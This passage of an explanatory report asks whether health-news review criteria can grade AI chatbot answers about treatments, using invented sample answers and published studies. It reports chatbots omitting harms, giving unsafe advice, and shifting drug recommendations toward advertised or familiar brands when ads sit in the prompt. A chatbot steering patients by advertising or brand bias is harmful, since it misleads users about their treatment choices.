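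Reviewers have even more room to disagree when a criterion has two parts. Schwitzer called the criterion on independent sources and conflicts of interest "double-barreled". A story might quote an independent expert but not mention that the lead researcher owns shares in the company that makes the treatment. Two reviewers who agreed on these facts could still give opposite verdicts, one failing the story for the missing disclosure and the other passing it because it quoted the expert.

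Reviewers also had to decide whether a criterion applied. One story in the complementary medicine study was headlined "Tomato and broccoli recipe to fight cancer". A reviewer could mark costs "not applicable" because everyone knows roughly what vegetables cost, or "unsatisfactory" because the story gave no price. Australian reviewers left costs unrated in a third of those 222 stories, compared with 16% of the American stories in Schwitzer's table. Diet stories probably explain some of the gap, but the two teams may also have used "not applicable" differently. Al-Jefri and colleagues report that a few reviewers occasionally marked a criterion satisfactory when it did not apply. Such choices can change a story's star rating, because "unsatisfactory" lowers the total and "not applicable" does not.

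Some verdicts also depend on what the reviewer knows. To judge the alternatives criterion, a reviewer needs to know the current treatments, perhaps from clinical guidelines. Otherwise, a story about a new drug may seem complete even though it omits an older one. If a news release is missing, similar stories in other outlets can suggest that a reporter relied on one, but a reviewer has to look for them. Media Doctor tried to match stories to reviewers' expertise, and usually paired a medical practitioner with a health academic who was not a physician. This made it more likely that one of them would notice a missing treatment, but it also meant that they began with different knowledge.

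### Why disease-mongering was the hardest criterion

According to Al-Jefri and colleagues, Schwitzer considered disease-mongering the most difficult criterion for reviewers to apply. Reviewers can check whether a story includes specific information about costs or harms, but to judge disease-mongering they have to compare the story's description of a condition with how common and serious it really is. That comparison isn't in the story, and experts may disagree about it.

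The same words can also be accurate for one patient and exaggerated for another. Schwitzer's examples were irritable bowel disorder, erectile dysfunction, restless legs and osteoporosis, all of which can be serious for some people. A reviewer who has treated severe cases may consider a frightening description fair, while one who worries about overtreatment may see it as an attempt to turn a passing nuisance into a disease.

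Consistency on the disease-mongering criterion is also hard to test. Reviewers passed 78% of American stories and about 90% of early Australian ones on it, so even reviewers who rarely flagged the same stories would agree most of the time. High raw agreement is therefore weak evidence that reviewers understand the criterion in the same way.

### What consensus scoring fixes and hides

Both sites published consensus verdicts, which are probably better than one reviewer's first impressions. One reviewer can point out a sentence about side effects that the other missed, or an alternative treatment the other didn't know about. Media Doctor's final check before publication would also have helped keep standards consistent between pairs.

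But agreement within a pair does not show that a different pair would have reached the same verdict. One reviewer may persuade the other with a good argument, or the other may simply defer to a more senior colleague. New Media Doctor reviewers would have learned the site's standards from their experienced partners, along with any quirks those partners had. A core group of eight people did most of the reviews, so the scores may be consistent mainly because the same people gave them. To test how reliable a consensus verdict is, a site would need two separate pairs to review the same stories, and the published papers don't report doing this.

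Inconsistent verdicts distort a single story's star rating more than an outlet's average, because harsh and lenient verdicts largely cancel out over hundreds of stories. Averaging does not remove a gradual change in standards, however, and Al-Jefri and colleagues warn that evaluators' views of what satisfies a criterion can vary, especially over a long period. The 5.1-point rise in Media Doctor's scores for online news is small enough that slightly more lenient reviewers could have produced it.

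Knowing where a story came from might also bias reviewers. Media Doctor rated each story as the product of its outlet. The site kept journalists' names off its pages, but its papers describe no attempt to hide the outlet from reviewers. A reviewer who had just seen a television program promote a vacuum treatment for cellulite might rate that program's next story more harshly. None of these papers reports a test for this bias.

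Raters of AI answers could have similar expectations. They may assume that the newest model is more accurate, or look harder for mistakes in a product they distrust. In the CLEAR study, the raters were the first and senior authors, who had helped design the questionnaire, and the paper does not mention hiding the chatbots' names from them. Removing the names would help, but raters could still recognize a product by its layout or citation style.

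### How well do raters agree on chatbot answers?

The closest evidence for AI answers comes from studies using DISCERN, a 1999 questionnaire for judging written information about treatment choices. It has 16 questions, each scored from 1 to 5, so totals run from 16 to 80. *Quality and readability of chatbot responses to patient questions* (Whittaker and Sun, 2025) combined 42 studies that used DISCERN on chatbot answers. DISCERN's developers recommend training raters, but none of the 42 studies reported doing so. In one study, raters' scores for the same answers differed by as much as 60 of a possible 64 points. The raters included patients, dental students and orthodontists, which may explain some of the gap.

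Newer studies of chatbot answers often report much better agreement. Many use the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which is roughly the share of the variation in scores due to differences between the answers rather than the raters. *Reliability and readability of five AI chatbots for concussion health advice* reports an ICC of 0.87 for two raters using DISCERN. *Evaluating the ability of AI chatbots to provide informed consent information* reports 0.95 for three clinicians who scored 24 answers about cancer surgery on a modified DISCERN. *Evaluation of the quality of information provided by ChatGPT*, which covered surgery to repair a torn biceps tendon, reports a kappa of 0.75 for three reviewers.

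Agreement was weaker in *Evaluation of accuracy, quality, and readability of information on hypothyroidism*. Two thyroid specialists rated three chatbots' answers to 27 questions, and the correlation between their ratings was 0.53 to 0.55. Correlation can also overstate agreement, because it would be a perfect 1 even if one specialist had rated every answer ten points higher than the other.

A high ICC is easier to get when the answers differ widely in quality, so these results don't necessarily mean that cancer clinicians are more careful than thyroid specialists. In the cancer study, Gemini's answers averaged 72.3 points and DeepSeek's 47.1, so the clinicians could differ by several points on each answer and still rank the answers in much the same order. The thyroid specialists' correlations were calculated for one chatbot at a time, and answers from a single model are likely to be more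 alike.

Agreement also depends on the form of the questionnaire. In *Assessment of the information quality of chatbot technologies on orthodontic miniscrews*, three residents scored the same chatbots on a modified DISCERN and on a simple Likert scale, a short scale on which the rater picks one point. Their ICCs were 0.93 to 0.98 on DISCERN but 0.60 to 0.79 on the Likert scale. DISCERN's specific questions probably helped the residents judge the same things. Adding up the scores for many questions also lets disagreements cancel out, so a high ICC for the total does not show that raters agreed on any particular question, such as whether an answer described the risks of treatment.

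When the residents scored the answers a second time, they agreed less with their own earlier scores (0.87 to 0.90) than they had with one another. This makes the DISCERN figures harder to trust, because people would normally be at least as consistent with themselves as with their colleagues.

### Are AI answers easier to rate than news?

These studies can't show whether raters agree more about news stories or AI answers, because none had the same raters score both with the same questions. Media Doctor's kappas of 0.49 to 0.74 were for separate satisfactory-or-not verdicts, while most of the chatbot figures are for total scores on a long scale. An ICC of 0.87 for those totals therefore can't be compared directly with a kappa of 0.74 for the verdicts.

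Some features of AI answers make rating easier. The biceps study also used the JAMA benchmarks, which check for named authors, references, disclosure of interests and dates. ChatGPT's answers had none of these and scored zero, so reviewers had little to disagree about. Raters may have more to decide when chatbots differ more on these points. In the concussion study, the chatbots' JAMA scores varied widely, and the raters' ICC on the benchmarks was 0.79. This was the lowest for any of the four instruments they used, although the difference could be due to chance.

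Raters can find it harder to decide which criteria apply to an AI answer than to a news story. A news story about a new drug is plainly about a treatment, but people also ask chatbots about symptoms or causes. *Evaluating the accuracy, reliability, and readability of AI chatbots* applied DISCERN to all 20 of its questions about postpartum depression, although some were not about treatment, and therefore used the scores only to compare chatbots. *Evaluation and Comparison of Large Language Model Responses to Frequently Asked Questions*, a study of knee pain, points out that scoring answers one at a time is an adaptation of DISCERN. It also warns that DISCERN does not establish whether an answer is correct, so raters can agree on a high score for an answer that contains an error.

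Older research on written replies to health questions is discouraging. Craigie reports a study in which five doctors from a specialist unit used a six-point scale to rate internet newsgroup threads about the disease they treated. Agreement was low for replies and absent for questions. The researchers tried several reliability statistics, which gave conflicting results, and none showed high reliability. Newsgroup posts are probably messier than chatbot answers, but these raters agreed poorly even though they were specialists and had designed the scale themselves.

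## Which criteria carry over to AI health answers?

Raters are more likely to disagree when a criterion doesn't suit the text they are rating. Scoring one AI answer on all ten criteria is a simple way to find the ones that fit poorly. The answer below is invented, as is the heart drug it discusses, which comes from the first section. For every 1,000 people who take the drug for ten years, it prevents 10 heart attacks and causes 5 serious bleeds. The user has named the drug and asked "Should I take this drug?", without mentioning age, health or other medicines.

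> *Invented answer:* This drug could be a good choice if you want to protect your heart. In a large ten-year trial, 3 in 100 people who took it had a heart attack, compared with 4 in 100 who didn't. Heart disease is the leading cause of death worldwide, so prevention is worth taking seriously. Like most medicines, the drug has side effects, including bleeding. Other ways to lower your risk include statins, blood pressure drugs, regular exercise and not smoking. Many cardiologists recommend it. You can get it on prescription, and the price depends on your insurance. Would you like help preparing questions for your doctor?

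| Criterion | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Costs | Satisfactory | It acknowledges cost, which by Schwitzer's account was enough |
| Benefits | Satisfactory | It gives the ten-year risk with and without the drug |
| Harms | Unsatisfactory | It mentions bleeding but not how often serious bleeding occurs |
| Evidence | Unsatisfactory | It leaves out whether the trial was randomized and whether other studies agree |
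| Disease-mongering | Satisfactory | It doesn't exaggerate heart disease or present ordinary experience as illness |
| Sources and conflicts of interest | Unsatisfactory | The "many cardiologists" have no names and no stated interests |
| Alternatives | Unsatisfactory | It lists four but compares none of them with the drug |
| Availability | Satisfactory | It tells the user that the drug is available on prescription |
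| Novelty | Not applicable | It makes no claim that the drug is new |
| Reliance on a news release | Not applicable | The rater has no release to compare it with |

The answer satisfies four of the eight rated criteria, or 50%, which equals three of five stars on Media Doctor's later scale. The mix of verdicts is deliberate, so the score does not indicate how real AI systems perform.

A more lenient rater could give the same answer another star. Media Doctor's 2005 wording was also milder. According to the list that Schwitzer and colleagues reproduce, a story only had to *mention* alternatives. Under that wording, the answer would meet the criteria for both harms and alternatives and score 75%.

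### Benefits, harms, alternatives and evidence

These four criteria need little change. Newspaper readers and chatbot users both need to know about the five extra bleeds when deciding whether to take the drug. The invented answer would meet the harms criterion if it added that 1.5 in 100 people had a serious bleed with the drug, compared with 1 in 100 without it.

The evidence criterion needs one adjustment. Most health news is about a single new study, so reviewers judged how well a story conveyed the strength of that study. A person asking a chatbot about a drug wants to know what all the research shows. *Key Concepts for Informed Choices*, a list of principles for judging claims about treatments, warns that one study in isolation can mislead. A chatbot could accurately describe one trial and its weaknesses but overlook three later trials that found no benefit. Its text might deserve a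 satisfactory verdict as a news story about the first trial, but it would be a bad answer for the user.

For the criterion on alternatives, an AI health answer should start its comparison from what the user already does. Unlike a newspaper reporter, a chatbot can ask whether the person reading takes a statin. If so, the useful comparison is between the statin alone and the statin plus the new drug.

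The disease-mongering criterion also carries over. A news story can exaggerate a condition to the public, and a chatbot can similarly persuade an individual user that tiredness is a disorder. However, the criterion covers only exaggeration, so a chatbot that dismissed a user's serious symptoms as normal aging would pass.

### Costs and availability depend on the user

The review sites knew roughly where their readers lived. Media Doctor's criterion was about availability in Australia. Explaining the American version, Schwitzer wrote that a reader should be able to answer "Is it actually available to me?" A national newspaper can usually answer that for most of its readers, but a chatbot with users in many countries has to know or ask where the user lives.

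Costs vary even more from one user to the next. In the AHCJ interview, Schwitzer described a review that faulted a story for leaving out a drug's list price of nearly $400,000 a year, which a competitor had reported. An uninsured patient would need that figure. A patient with good insurance might pay a small fraction of it, and one whose insurer refused to cover the drug might never get the drug.

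Some cost information that suits a newspaper is of little use to a patient. Schwitzer's reviewers suggested that a story about an experimental Alzheimer's vaccine could have cited a British estimate that such a vaccine would justify a price of up to $1,175 a dose if it delayed the disease by five years. Newspaper readers may want to know that as taxpayers and voters, but a person asking whether to take a drug mainly wants to know what they will have to pay.

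The American standard for discussing cost is also too lenient for a chatbot. "The price depends on your insurance" is true of nearly every prescription drug in the United States, so a model could add it to every answer without informing the user. A better criterion would require a price or price range with the country and date, or a question about the user's location and insurance. Raters would also need to know what information the chatbot already had about the user, because American prices are the wrong answer for someone who mentioned living in Leeds.

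### Novelty often doesn't apply

Media Doctor reviewed only stories about new interventions, according to the University of Newcastle's *Media Doctor*, so checking whether the interventions really were new made sense. Chatbot users also ask about decades-old treatments, such as aspirin and hip replacements, and for most of those questions the right verdict on novelty is "not applicable".

The novelty criterion is still useful when an answer calls something a breakthrough. Newness can matter to a patient even when the answer doesn't mention it, because doctors may not yet know a new drug's rare or delayed harms. That information belongs under the harms and evidence criteria, where a rater can judge it without deciding whether the drug is novel.

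A chatbot may write an answer today using information from before a safety warning or a change in guidelines. A news story's date shows readers how old the story is, but the date of a chatbot's answer doesn't show how old its information is. None of the ten criteria covers this problem. A replacement for the novelty criterion could check whether the answer reflects current guidance and gives the date of its main source.

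### What could replace the news-release criterion?

Schwitzer's reason for the news-release criterion was that readers deserve to know if a story includes no original reporting. By that standard, every chatbot answer would fail, because chatbots don't interview researchers or patients. The underlying worry still applies, though, since an answer can repeat an account from someone with something to sell.

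A suitable replacement would check whether the answer relies entirely or mostly on one source, or on promotional pages such as a manufacturer's website or a clinic's advertisement for its own treatment. A rater has to open the links and find where the information came from, not just count them, because three news sites may all have copied the same company announcement.

If an answer gives no sources, marking the replacement criterion "not applicable" for lack of information rewards the chatbot for omitting them. The invented answer scores 50% on that basis. Marking the criterion unsatisfactory would lower its score to four out of nine, or 44%. That seems fairer, provided that the rater applies the rule to every chatbot.

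There is a precedent for changing the list to suit the text. When HealthNewsReview.org began reviewing news releases themselves, it used slightly different criteria.

### Conflicts of interest now include advertising

A rater can check the sources in an AI answer much as a reviewer checked those in a news story. If an answer cites a trial that the manufacturer paid for, the user should learn that. The company that runs the chatbot may also have a conflict of interest. Schwitzer had the same concern about news, and his list of common flaws includes stories whose reporter or news organization had accepted something of value from a source.

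OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on February 9, 2026. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* says that users on the Free and Go plans may see labeled ads below an answer, and that the company selects these ads partly by the topic of the conversation. By October, ads were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

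OpenAI's February announcement, *Testing ads in ChatGPT*, ruled out ads near "sensitive or regulated topics like health, mental health or politics". In April, OpenAI stopped automatically blocking ads from conversations about medical advice. The November 20 version of its *Ad policies* (2026) still bans ads from conversations about a sensitive health condition that affects the user, a relative or a close friend. For other conversations, OpenAI may approve American health advertisers case by case, in categories that include hospitals, health insurance, medical tests, dietary supplements and disease awareness campaigns.

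Prescription drugs are not on that list, and OpenAI's *Commerce policies* also ban them from its shopping listings. The maker of the invented heart drug therefore couldn't advertise it directly in ChatGPT under the published rules. It might get around this with an awareness campaign, which can enlarge the market for a drug by publicizing the disease without naming the drug. If OpenAI approved such a campaign, a carefully worded answer could appear above an ad that exaggerated the condition.

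It is also hard to tell which conversations are off limits. "Should I take this drug?" is about the user's own health, but it doesn't disclose a condition. *OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, expresses doubt that a language model can reliably identify sensitive topics among billions of highly personal questions.

Ads appear with some health questions. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (2026) reports that SE Ranking, which sells ad-tracking software, found ads on about 29% of commercial healthcare prompts in a July test. SE Ranking chose prompts with a commercial purpose and didn't publish the list, so the figure doesn't show how often ads appear beside personal medical questions or whether OpenAI broke its own rules.

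Hospitals are already buying ads in ChatGPT. *WebMD Ignite Introduces ChatGPT Advertising Offering for Health Systems* (Pennic, 2026) reports that one of the first campaigns by WebMD Ignite, a health marketing company, promotes heart care at an academic medical center. Google has gone further by allowing ads for some drugs. *Google Ads For AI Mode & AI Overviews May Show Pharmaceutical Drugs* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that Google confirmed the change in October 2026 for AI Mode and AI Overviews, its AI-written search answers.

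OpenAI says that ads don't influence ChatGPT's answers and that the model can't see them by default. This separation matters because an ad that a model does see can change its answers. In an experiment with 12 models and 33 physician-written cases, placing a clearly labeled drug ad in the prompt raised the share of responses that chose the advertised drug from 35% to 47.6% (described in Shryock, 2026, *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads*).

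The effect varied by company. *ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude : une publicité suffit à orienter leurs recommandations de médicaments* (2026), a French account of the same study, gives increases of more than 20 percentage points for Google's three Gemini models and 3 to 18 points for OpenAI's models. Anthropic's three most advanced Claude models in the test showed no clear effect.

A rater using the news criteria could easily miss this influence. The ads mostly shifted the choice between acceptable drugs, so the answers still followed medical guidelines, and only about 30% of them mentioned the ad. The experiment differed from normal ChatGPT use because the researchers put the ad directly into the question. The closest equivalent in ChatGPT is a menu option that lets a user share an ad with the model and ask about it.

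A model can also favor a product when nobody has paid for an ad. *When AI Recommends a Drug, Marketing May Be Calling the Shots* (Wanjek, 2026) reports a study in which five leading models strongly preferred familiar drug brands to alternatives with the same active ingredient. In a simulation, those choices substantially raised the cost of the medicines. Disclosing payments would not reveal this bias, but a good answer on costs and alternatives might correct it.

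Companies that run chatbots sell other health products. Fred Pennic (2026), in *HLTH26*, covers the November expansion of OpenAI's healthcare business and names CVS Health, which owns a pharmacy chain, and the insurer Cigna. These ties would be relevant if a user asked ChatGPT where to fill a prescription or which insurance to buy, though they don't show that it favors either company.

Raters should therefore split this criterion. They can judge the independence and interests of the cited sources for each answer. The company's interests are the same for every answer, so an auditor can report them once for each chatbot, along with its advertising rules. Any ads on the screen need a separate record, because a rater who sees only the answer's text will miss them.

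### An answer is for one person

A newspaper prints one story for everyone, but some medical advice should depend on the patient. In 2009 the US Preventive Services Task Force, an expert panel, recommended that the decision to begin regular mammograms before age 50 "should be an individual one and take patient context into account". Schwitzer found that many news stories missed or ignored this part, and some ridiculed it. A chatbot could ask about the patient's context and use it in its answer.

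The invented drug shows how much a person's circumstances can matter. Suppose it cuts everyone's heart attack risk by 25% and causes five extra serious bleeds per 1,000 people, whatever their starting risk.

| Ten-year risk of a heart attack without the drug | Heart attacks prevented per 1,000 people treated | Extra serious bleeds per 1,000 people treated |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.5 | 5 |
| 4% | 10 | 5 |
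| 20% | 50 | 5 |

The drug causes two serious bleeds for every heart attack it prevents among people in the first row, but prevents ten heart attacks for every serious bleed it causes among people in the last row. Real bleeding risks would vary too, and a heart attack and a bleed may not be equally bad. Still, an answer that gave the trial's average figures would get the same verdicts no matter which of these people had asked. Prescrire, a French drug bulletin, bases a treatment decision mainly on the balance of harms and benefits for the particular patient, which none of the ten criteria assess.

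Some chatbots now have the information to do better. Since July 2026, American users have been able to connect medical records and Apple Health data to ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026). EMARKETER's *OpenAI’s broader ‘Health in ChatGPT’ rollout tests consumer trust in AI* notes that the feature is available on the plans with ads, Free and Go. OpenAI doesn't use the connected information, or conversations that draw on it, to target ads, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*.

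An AI's answer is harder to grade when the AI is connected to the patient's medical records. If the records show a recent stomach bleed, an answer that doesn't account for it is dangerous, but a rater without the records can't tell.

A chatbot's answer to the same question can also vary between runs, because chatbots usually generate text with some randomness. Small changes in the question's wording can change the answer too. Suppose a chatbot gives the frequency of serious bleeding in seven out of ten runs. A rater who reads only one answer will record a pass or a fail and miss that three in ten users don't get the figure.

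A conversation can also go on for several turns. The invented answer ends with an offer of help, and the user could reply by asking how common the bleeding is. A rater then has to decide whether to grade the first answer or the whole conversation, a choice that raters of printed stories never had to make.

Many health questions don't involve an intervention. Besides the question about kissing and AIDS, Sallam and colleagues asked chatbots why the COVID-19 vaccine contains a tracking microchip, to see how the chatbots would handle the question's false premise. Neither question involves a treatment choice, so a good answer doesn't need to cover prices or alternatives.

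Other users describe symptoms. If someone reports crushing chest pain and shortness of breath, the answer should tell them to call an ambulance. Most of the ten criteria don't apply to that advice, so too few could be rated for the answer to receive a total under Media Doctor's rule. AI answers to questions about symptoms are common enough for this to matter. A Stanford report cited by Jasmine Pennic found Google's AI Overviews in 92% of symptom-related searches and 90% of searches about treatments.

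### What the criteria never measured

The largest gap in the criteria is that they don't check factual accuracy. If the invented answer claimed that only 1 in 100 people taking the drug had a heart attack, it would make the drug's benefit look three times as large as it is, yet still be rated satisfactory for giving a number. Reviewers of news stories often had the journal article and could notice such a mistake, but a rater of an AI answer may not know which study a number came from.

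The criteria also assume that sources exist. A language model can invent a reference with plausible authors, a journal and a year. A rater who doesn't look it up may rate the answer higher on evidence because of a study that was never done. Raters need a separate check that each source exists and supports the claim it is cited for.

The criteria for medical news leave out urgency because few readers consult a newspaper in an emergency. Experts can easily overlook it too. Before testing chatbots with the CLEAR questionnaire, Sallam and colleagues had 32 health professionals use it to rate short statements the team had written. One statement correctly called a heart attack a serious emergency and listed its symptoms, but left out what to do. The professionals gave it an average of 20.2 out of 25, in the range the researchers labeled "very good".

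Unlike the news criteria, CLEAR has items for accuracy and irrelevant material. It also requires content to be concise. The ten news criteria don't penalize length, and a longer text has more chances to include what the rater is looking for. Someone who asks a chatbot a five-word question may not finish reading a long answer.

Australia's Media Doctor also didn't score tone. Its reviewers could criticize sensational language or an inappropriate headline only in their comments. In an AI answer, the equivalent might be a warm, confident opening such as "this drug could be a good choice", which can influence a user more than the numbers that follow.

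### Do DISCERN and decision-aid standards fill the gaps?

DISCERN is closer to this task than the news criteria because it is meant for patients choosing a treatment. Its first eight questions cover a publication's reliability, including its aims, sources, dates, balance and discussion of uncertainty. The next seven cover treatment choices, and the last is an overall rating.

A patient decision aid is a leaflet, website or video that helps someone choose between medical options. The International Patient Decision Aid Standards set out what an aid should contain and how developers should produce and test it. They call for more detailed information about risks than DISCERN does, and they require developers to present the good and bad features of each option in equal detail.

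| Subject | Ten news criteria | DISCERN | Decision-aid standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits | Numbers expected | Description is enough | Probabilities expected |
| Harms | Frequency expected | Description is enough | Probabilities expected |
| Having no treatment | Part of the alternatives criterion | Separate question | Included where appropriate |
| Costs | Separate criterion | No question | No core requirement |
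| Sources | Independent comment | Sources and their dates | References and publication date |
| Financial interests | Interests of the people quoted | No separate question | Who funded the aid |
| What matters to the patient | Not covered | Support for shared decisions | Help with weighing the options |
| Factual accuracy | No direct check | No direct check | Expert review during development |
| Urgent symptoms | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

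The invented answer would score better on harms with DISCERN than with the American news criteria, because DISCERN doesn't require the frequency of bleeding. It would score worse on sources, since it gives neither a reference nor a date. Using DISCERN alone would leave out costs entirely and lose the requirement for numbers, which is one of the main strengths of the news criteria.

The decision-aid standards offer the most useful additions. Numbers for different options should cover the same period and the same number of people, such as heart attacks and bleeds per 1,000 people over ten years. An aid should also help patients consider which outcomes matter most to them, a discussion that suits a chatbot well. One person may fear a heart attack most, while another who has had a serious bleed may refuse to risk a second.

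The standards for a decision aid's content carry over to chatbots much better than the standards for its development. Developers can send a decision aid to experts and test it with patients before publishing it, and every patient then gets the tested version. A chatbot writes a new answer each time, so nobody can review it in advance.

### Can a better answer get a lower score?

The main argument for using the news criteria is that they cover what a decision requires, whoever writes the text. *Key Concepts for Informed Choices*, which isn't specific to journalism, supports this argument. It also tells people to weigh benefits and savings against harms and costs, and to be wary of competing interests and of treatments that are merely new. It adds two points missing from the news list. The description of the patient's problem must be correct, and the people in the studies should not differ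 in important ways from the person making the choice.

The main argument against is that a complete answer can bury the advice. Here is another invented answer to the same question, slightly shorter than the first:

> *Invented answer:* Probably not if your risk of a heart attack is low, because the drug can cause serious bleeding. In the main trial, for every 1,000 people who took it for ten years, it prevented about 10 heart attacks and caused about 5 serious bleeds. The benefit is larger if your risk is high. Have you ever had a serious bleed, and do you take aspirin or a blood thinner? Either could rule this drug out. If you know your ten-year heart risk, I can estimate the benefit for you.

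This answer is more useful than the first. It puts the benefit and the main harm on the same scale, explains who is likely to benefit, and includes questions about facts that could make the drug unsafe. But it would be rated satisfactory on only three of the eight criteria: benefits, harms and disease-mongering. It omits costs, availability, independent sources and other treatments, and it describes the evidence no better than the first answer did. Its score of 38% earns two stars, fewer than the three given to the first answer.

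Follow-up questions make some of those omissions less serious. People know that drugs cost money, and a patient who forgets to ask the price will usually learn it before taking the first pill. But someone who has never heard that a drug can cause serious bleeding won't know to ask how often it happens. The first answer should therefore include the size of the benefit, the serious harms and anything that could rule the treatment out. It should also mention another treatment if that one is clearly better, because the user may not know it exists. Prices and availability can often be left out until the user asks.

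Schwitzer similarly told AHCJ that "this isn't a cookbook" and that journalists could leave out some of the criteria without ruining a story.

The separate verdicts therefore carry over better than the total score. The harms criterion correctly rates the second answer above the first. The total score ranks the first higher because that answer gets two satisfactory verdicts for one vague sentence about prescriptions and insurance, while the second gets only one for stating how often the drug causes serious bleeding.

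## How do AI answers do on benefits, harms, evidence and sources?

One web search and one search of PubMed, a database of medical research, turned up no published study that scored AI answers on all ten criteria, though a wider search might find one. In the closest work, *Assessing the accuracy and explainability of using ChatGPT*, researchers instead had GPT-3.5 score news stories that HealthNewsReview.org had already reviewed.

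The evidence on AI answers therefore comes from studies that each covered one or two of the same points, using their own questions and scoring rules. Many of them tested models from 2024 or early 2025, and newer models may do better or worse.

### Benefits and harms

Reviewers of medical news often faulted stories for leaving out harms. In *Are AI chatbots concordant with evidence-based cancer screening recommendations?* (2025), Nickel, Ayre and colleagues found that ChatGPT's answers about prostate cancer screening covered nearly all the harms but left out the main benefits. In March 2024 they asked GPT-3.5, then the free model, seven questions about the benefits and harms of breast and prostate cancer screening. Experts compared the answers with 60 items from the US Preventive Services Task Force's recommendations. The answers fully agreed with 43 items, partly agreed with 3 and failed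 on 14.

Eight of the failures were omissions. Six of these were in the three prostate answers, which all left out two benefits of screening: fewer deaths from prostate cancer and fewer cancers that spread. The same answers fully matched 19 of 21 items on harms, including incontinence and the treatment of cancers that would never have caused trouble. The six failures that weren't omissions all came from the answer for a 75-year-old woman.

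These results probably overstate how well AI answers cover harms, because every question asked about harms. Someone who types "should I have a PSA test?" might get an answer that says less about incontinence. The items also named each harm without requiring a number, so an answer could match the item on false alarms without saying how often they occur. This requirement is closer to Media Doctor's early wording than to the stricter American wording.

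Broader tests also found many omissions. In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (Draelos, Afreen and colleagues, 2025), physicians judged 888 answers to everyday questions, such as how to treat a baby's fever. The answers came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3 models between September and December 2024. Important information was missing from 18% to 22% of each chatbot's answers. The share of unsafe answers ranged from 5% for Claude to 13% for GPT-4o and Llama. One GPT-4o answer suggested water for a constipated baby without warning that infants under six months shouldn't have it. The most common fault was not asking for details about the patient that the answer depended on. Only one physician judged the answers to each question, and another might have judged them differently.

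AI-written search answers had similar gaps. *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) examined results for 1,508 real searches about pregnancy and baby care. Only 11% of AI Overviews included medical safeguards, as did 7% of Featured Snippets, the extracts from web pages that Google shows near the top of its results. When both appeared on the same page, they were inconsistent with each other in a third of cases.

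In the most recent large test, from September 16–18, 2026, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026, *Does the Citation Matter?*) sent Google 3,611 questions from HealthBench, an OpenAI test set of health conversations with grading criteria written by physicians. A language model, GPT-4.1, graded the answers. Google's AI Overviews earned 54.2% of the available points for accuracy and 21.6% for completeness. Missing content accounted for 89% of the accuracy points they lost, and stated errors for the other 11%.

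The overviews scored low on completeness partly because the physicians wrote their criteria for chatbot answers, which tend to be longer than the average overview's 283 words. The errors are harder to excuse. Of the 2,065 overviews for which physicians had named a specific false or harmful claim to avoid, 22.2% made at least one such claim. One was that blood tests every two weeks are enough for a drug that can become toxic within days. Draelos and colleagues point out that HealthBench penalizes only the unsafe claims that physicians thought to list, so the overviews may also have contained others. The overviews did well on emergencies, directing people to care with appropriate urgency in 94.9% of the relevant cases.

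### Numbers and risk words

None of these researchers reported how often answers gave a treatment's absolute effect, the most important figure for the benefits criterion. Two experiments come close by testing how models handle numbers and words used in place of numbers.

In *Explicit Prompting Unlocks Evidence Transfer in LLM-Generated Medical Risk Summaries*, Ahamed, Ash and Matthews tested whether ChatGPT would use the figures in a research paper. In December 2024 they gave ChatGPT-4 a Harvard Health article for patients and a research paper on each of six procedures, including chemotherapy and liver biopsy. They asked it to explain the risks to an average patient as a doctor would. The papers contained 50 items that the explanations could have used, 30 of them numbers.

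| What the researchers did | Numbers used | Other side effects used | Research findings used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uploaded both documents with a general request | 0 of 30 | 0 of 13 | 0 of 7 |
| Named both documents and allowed details from the paper | 27 of 30 | 13 of 13 | 7 of 7 |

ChatGPT also left out the numbers when it had only the paper. In the chemotherapy paper, 95% of patients had weakness and 77% had nausea, but ChatGPT wrote that patients "may feel very tired or weak". The researchers report the same pattern with GPT-5 but give no date for that test.

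A result of zero against 94% is unusually clear-cut, but it comes from one run per condition, and a second person checked the coding for chemotherapy only. Using more of a paper is also not always an improvement. One item counted as a success was the idea that fasting before chemotherapy reduces side effects, and a HealthNewsReview.org reviewer would have wanted to know how good the evidence for that was. Still, the experiment suggests that an answer without numbers can reflect the wording of the request more than what the model can do. A patient who asks how many people in 100 get a side effect may get a much better answer than one who asks about "the risks".

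If a model describes a probability without a number, the reader has to interpret a word such as "rare". In *Large Language Models and Communication of Medical Probabilities*, Jackson, Andreadis and Ancker (2025) asked four models what ten such words meant, with 800 questions per model, on March 10–13, 2025. ChatGPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 gave no number about 93% of the time, Grok 2.0 76% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 31% of the time. The odds of getting no number were 4.6 times as high when the question was worded anxiously and about 3.3 times as high when the condition was severe, although patients in these situations have the most reason to want one.

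The researchers then told the models to answer with a single percentage. The table compares the models' average answers with the definitions the European Commission recommends for side effects on drug labels, and with people's average guesses in earlier studies.

| Word | European definition | Average of the four models | People's average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 0.01% to 0.1% | 4.2% | 10.0% |
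| Uncommon | 0.1% to 1% | 11.8% | 17.6% |
| Common | 1% to 10% | 36.2% | 58.7% |
| Very common | 10% or more | 64.8% | 60.1% |

The models' average estimate for "rare" is about 40 times the top of the European range. Estimates also varied between models. For "common", Claude's estimate was 16.5% and Gemini's was 65.5%. These estimates are reasonable for everyday speech, but they would badly mislead someone who copied "rare" from a European drug leaflet and asked a chatbot what it meant.

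Jackson and colleagues tested how models interpret risk words, not how often chatbots use them in place of numbers. Readers tend to overestimate a risk when a writer describes it in words instead of numbers. *Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information* describes a study of 120 patients taking statins. Those who read that a side effect was "common" put the risk at 34.2% on average, compared with 8.1% for those who saw the equivalent number. For "rare", the averages were 18.0% and 2.1%. An answer that mentions "rare" bleeding could therefore frighten a patient away from a drug they would have accepted if they had seen the number.

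### Do AI summaries overstate the evidence?

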